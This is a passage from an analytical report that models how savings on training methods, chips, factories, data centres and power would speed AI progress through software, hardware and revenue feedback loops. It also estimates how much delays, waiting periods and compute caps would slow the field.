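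| Chan and colleagues | 1.2–1.9 | 9–15% |
| Forethought, growing chip supply | 1–4 | 7–33% |

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Forethought raises its estimate because better software also gives models new abilities, whereas Tadepalli treats new abilities separately. How research effort is measured matters just as much. Tadepalli counts staff, but if he also counted the computing used for experiments, effort would have grown by 1.15 a year on the log scale instead of 0.86, and his efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

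Whether to count that computing depends on whether researchers can do without it. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies can substitute staff for computing. When they counted all research computing, staff could replace it easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When they instead assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that staff could not replace computing.

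In the second case, software is much less likely to accelerate by itself, but a cost saving is worth more. If AI supplies plenty of labour and the number of experiments limits research, 11.1 percent more computing allows 11.1 percent more experiments and up to 11.1 percent more research. That is several times the 1.9 percent in the earlier example, where the tasks that needed people limited research.

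For training, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing available. Capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training computing. Once *A* passes *T*, further research on algorithms adds nothing, and capability stays at *T*². A ten percent saving on training would then raise this ceiling by 23.5 percent, because *T* is squared.

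In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, the largest algorithmic gains depended on scale, which suggests that real AI research is partly like this. But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have, as university laboratories already do.

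## How chips, power and revenue carry a saving forward

If the number of chips were fixed, a saving could feed back into AI progress only through better software. But the supply of chips grows every year, and AI may eventually help design and make them. Better models also earn revenue that pays for more computing. These routes all take longer than software research, and most depend on factories, buildings and power lines.

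### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and ways of using finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories, which increases the number of chips rather than their quality.

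The software loop is the quickest, because training a new model takes about three months and improving a finished one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but factories need months to install a new manufacturing technique. Either way, the new chips start out as a tiny part of those in use. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that factories take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Epoch AI's latest count shows the stock growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, which means it doubles in about nine months. The production loop is the slowest, since a new factory takes years to build.

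To compare the delays, suppose that three different ten percent savings arrive on January 1, 2027. One is a training method that needs ten percent less computing. It works on every chip right away, and the first model trained with it could be ready in April.

Another is a chip design that does the same work for ten percent less money. In this case, the design reaches data centres in July 2027, and every AI chip made from then on uses it. The stock of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, and 30 percent of the older chips go out of use each year, the depreciation rate in *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model.

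The last is a ten percent cheaper way to build chip factories. *GATE* cites a construction time of 1.6 to 2.2 years, so a factory begun in January 2027 would start production between August 2028 and March 2029. We assume chipmakers spend the whole saving on extra factories, and that the factories begun in 2027 make 30 percent of the AI chips sold in 2029.

| Date | Extra computing from the training method | From the chip design | From the cheaper factories |
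|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |
| July 2027 | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |
| January 2028 | 11.1% | 5.3% | 0 |
| July 2028 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 0 |
| January 2029 | 11.1% | 9.6% | about 0 |
| January 2030 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 2.4% |

By January 2030, a developer could have finished twelve consecutive three-month training runs. The software saving could therefore have helped with twelve rounds of research before the cheaper factories made much difference.

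Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate the loops in the same order. Software research comes first because it is entirely virtual and developers can collect data on their own work. Chip research comes next because it relies on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice. Factory work comes last because it needs advanced robots.

### The returns to chip research

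The slower feedback loops may be stronger. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of the resources put into hardware research has historically led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

If chip research permanently cost ten percent less, the same budget would buy 11.1 percent more of it. With a return of five, a dollar would eventually buy 1.111⁵, or 1.69, times as much computation as it would without the saving. The same saving on software research, with a return of 1.2, would eventually raise efficiency by 13 percent.

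But the chip gain takes much longer to arrive. In the Jones equation, 11.1 percent more research at first only makes progress 11.1 percent faster, so chips that would have become 30 percent more cost-effective in a year become about 34 percent more cost-effective. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, half of the eventual gain arrives in about 13 years. For software whose efficiency triples every year, half of its smaller eventual gain arrives in about nine months. The chip saving overtakes the software saving only after about five years, not counting the time needed to make the chips.

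The return of five counts laboratories, materials and machines as well as people's thinking. AI that supplied only the thinking would get a lower return, though Davidson and colleagues still expect more than one doubling for each doubling of effort. They think today's kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold before it reaches physical limits. At 30 percent a year, the hundredfold improvement would take 18 years.

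The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, as long as raw materials last. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50 percent with the software loop alone, 65 percent with chip technology alone, 80 percent with chip production alone and 90 percent with all three. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

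### When the loops add up

Revenue can strengthen the loops long before AI fully automates any of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

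Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI and split it into three parts:

1. In the research loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better still.
2. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more training computing and data. This loop works even if nobody finds a new algorithm.
3. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more research computing, and that computing helps to find better algorithms.

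AI progress accelerates by itself if the three add up to more than one:

*ac* ÷ (1 − *b*) + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *cy*(*e* + *k*) ÷ (1 − *b*) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity. The first two values below and *c* are chosen to match the 0.6 estimate for the research loop in the last section. The other values are illustrative.

| Symbol | One percent more of this | Raises this | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | AI capability | Yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.6% |
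| *b* | Algorithmic efficiency | Yearly improvement in algorithms | 0 |
| *c* | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 1% |
| *y* | AI capability | Revenue | 0.3% |
| *t* | Training computing | AI capability | 1% |
| *d* | Data | AI capability | 0.2% |
| *e* | Computing for experiments | Yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.3% |
| *k* | Computing to run AI researchers | Yearly improvement in algorithms | 0.1% |

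Both *c* and *t* equal one because the example measures capability by effective compute. The three loops are then:

Research: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

Revenue to training computing and data: 0.3 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.36

Revenue to research computing: 1 × 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.12

None of them comes close to one, but the sum is 1.08, so progress accelerates.

The result depends heavily on *y*, the response of revenue. A permanent ten percent cut in the price of computing directly adds 0.105 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.148, to capability on a natural-log scale. If the loops sum to less than one, they multiply that gain by 1 ÷ (1 − sum).

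| Response of revenue (*y*) | Sum of the loops | Eventual rise in effective compute | Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 45% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 85% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 530% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | No limit in the model | No limit in the model |

The gains near the threshold are large, but they would take many rounds of investment to build up. As in the software-only models, a saving can push the loops past the threshold only if it changes the elasticities.

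Nobody has measured *y* well. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Effective compute has grown about 9.9-fold a year, and dividing the log of revenue growth by the log of compute growth gives a *y* of 0.48. That would bring the sum to 1.37. However, some of the revenue came from customers who were just starting to use AI and would have paid for older models too.

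*y* looks tiny for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years, and on average the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If effective compute keeps growing at the same rate, that implies a *y* of about 0.001. The revenue loops are therefore strong for AI companies, which can draw money and chips away from other uses, but so far very weak for the whole economy, which must eventually supply both.

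That could change if AI automated more work. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives five to 20 years for feedback loops outside algorithms and a few months for algorithms.

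The condition also assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue and that the extra money buys computing at the usual price. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer tries to double its computing at once, chips and power will probably cost more.

### Paying more to grow faster

*GATE* allows for this by making computing more expensive the faster the stock expands. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and everything else. The planner aims to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, not to beat a rival. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop. An optional version adds uncertainty, which tends to reduce investment.

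In the simplest version of the formula, the cost of new computing is proportional to (1 + *x*)^χ − 1, where *x* is the amount added as a multiple of the existing stock. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and the paper considers values above 2.

Suppose χ is 3. For the stock to grow to 2.6 times its size in a year while 30 percent of it wears out, *x* has to be 1.9, and the cost is 2.9³ − 1, or 23.4 units. If prices fall by ten percent, the same budget covers 26 units at the old prices, which raises *x* to 2.0, since 3³ − 1 is 26. The planner gets 5 percent more new computing instead of 11 percent, because expanding faster raises the cost per unit.

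Recent spending shows less sign of such steep costs. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has grown by about 70 percent a year, while sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore bought around 47 percent more capacity each year, which is at least the gain expected from better chips alone. This is only a rough check, because AI has taken a growing share of that spending. The shortages of memory and grid power have also worsened since 2024.

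### How fast supply can grow

The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though individual projects vary widely. xAI finished its first Colossus site, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, while Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of at least one gigawatt were due to open in 2026, and that Colossus 2 was on course to be the fastest built, at 12 months.

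Cheaper construction would not shorten every stage. When Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate when a site will start operating, it normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the building and installing racks and networks. Very large sites partly avoid this delay by opening one building at a time.

Connecting a data center to the grid can take much longer than building it. In the United States, the waits of two and a half to five years described earlier are longer than most construction times. A new 50-megawatt site waits about eight years in London and about ten in Amsterdam, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by Archdesk, a construction software company. Archdesk also reports that when the research firm Sightline Climate checked, only about 5 of the roughly 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 were under construction.

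The American grid as a whole is large enough to power AI data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that those in the country will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and the upper figure is about 5 percent of average generating capacity. The difficulty is delivering power to a particular site on time and getting permission to use it there. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans one of its Stargate sites, has banned any further data centres.

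When a site's power supply is fixed, a chip that does the same work with ten percent less power lets the owner fit 11.1 percent more computing into the site. Cutting the chip's price by ten percent doesn't let the owner install any more chips if each one draws as much power as before. Counted only as a cost saving, the lower power use would take about 0.7 percent off the yearly bill, because electricity is only 7 percent of that bill.

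Better chips have supplied much of the recent growth in computing. Epoch AI reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing every seven. At the largest sites, power has therefore grown by a factor of 2.3 a year and computing by a factor of 3.3, so computing per watt has risen by about 40 percent a year.

Chips are also scarce because of a memory shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. If memory plants take as long to build as the factories in *GATE*, a plant begun in January 2027 would open too late to relieve the shortage.

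### Higher prices instead of more chips

When chip supply can't grow, a saving on other parts of a project mainly gives buyers more money to bid for the same chips. Suppose developers spend $1 billion on a group of data centres, with $700 million going to 20,000 chips at $35,000 each and $300 million to buildings and power. If buildings and power become ten percent cheaper, developers save $30 million. If they spend that on chips but chipmakers can't supply any more, the price rises to $36,500 per chip and developers get no more computing.

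The outcome depends on how flexible supply is. Suppose a government refunds ten percent of the price of every AI chip, and developers' total spending after the refund stays the same.

| Extra chips supplied when the price rises one percent | Rise in chip price | Rise in chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 3% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| No limit | 0 | 11.1% |

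In the first row, chipmakers end up with the entire refund. In practice, some of the extra demand would lengthen queues rather than raise prices, because Nvidia seems to charge less than buyers would pay. Higher prices also give chipmakers a reason to expand production, so a saving that only raises prices in 2027 could still lead to more chips in 2029.

Two kinds of saving avoid this problem. One increases the supply of the scarce item, such as by getting more usable memory chips from each wafer. The other is better software, which gets more work from chips that developers already have.

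### What a month is worth

When buildings and power are the limit, saving time can be worth as much as saving money. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or about $0.7 billion for each month of computing. Finishing the site a month early makes that computing available a month sooner.

If the site takes 18 months to build, a ten percent faster schedule saves 1.8 months, worth about $1.3 billion. Cutting ten percent from the $14 billion cost of the building, cooling and grid connection saves almost the same amount, $1.4 billion. In a shortage, the faster schedule is better because it provides computing that might not otherwise be available to buy.

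The market value of the time saved may be higher. At the rental price used earlier, a gigawatt of H100s would bring in about $1.65 billion a month. But finishing a building a month early would earn extra revenue only if the chips and power were ready too.

### Delaying one training run

A recent delay helps show how much a small change to one project affects the whole field. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

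Each day of delay to the run therefore sets the field back by about an hour and a half. The effect is probably so small because other developers carry on as before, and Anthropic can use its researchers, current models and idle chips for other work in the meantime.

A saving on one run probably affects the rest of the field as little as a delay does. Ten percent more efficient computing gives a developer about 17 days of progress. If the ratio for delays also applied to savings, the whole field would move forward by about one day. The comparison is loose, because making a model slightly better is different from releasing it late, and the forecasting model has many uncertain inputs.

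Recurring changes have far larger effects than one-off changes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to study a rule that makes developers wait after training each frontier model before using it for their own research. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days, roughly 40 times the effect of a day of Anthropic's one-off delay. The effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

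A lasting change in computing across the industry matters even more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing that developers may spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts with a share of 64 percent, so the cap cuts its computing for that work by a factor of 4.3. A ten percent saving works in the opposite direction and is about 7 percent as large on a log scale. By simple proportion, a permanent saving that reached every developer's research would bring the explosion forward by nearly four weeks, compared with about a day for a saving on a single run.
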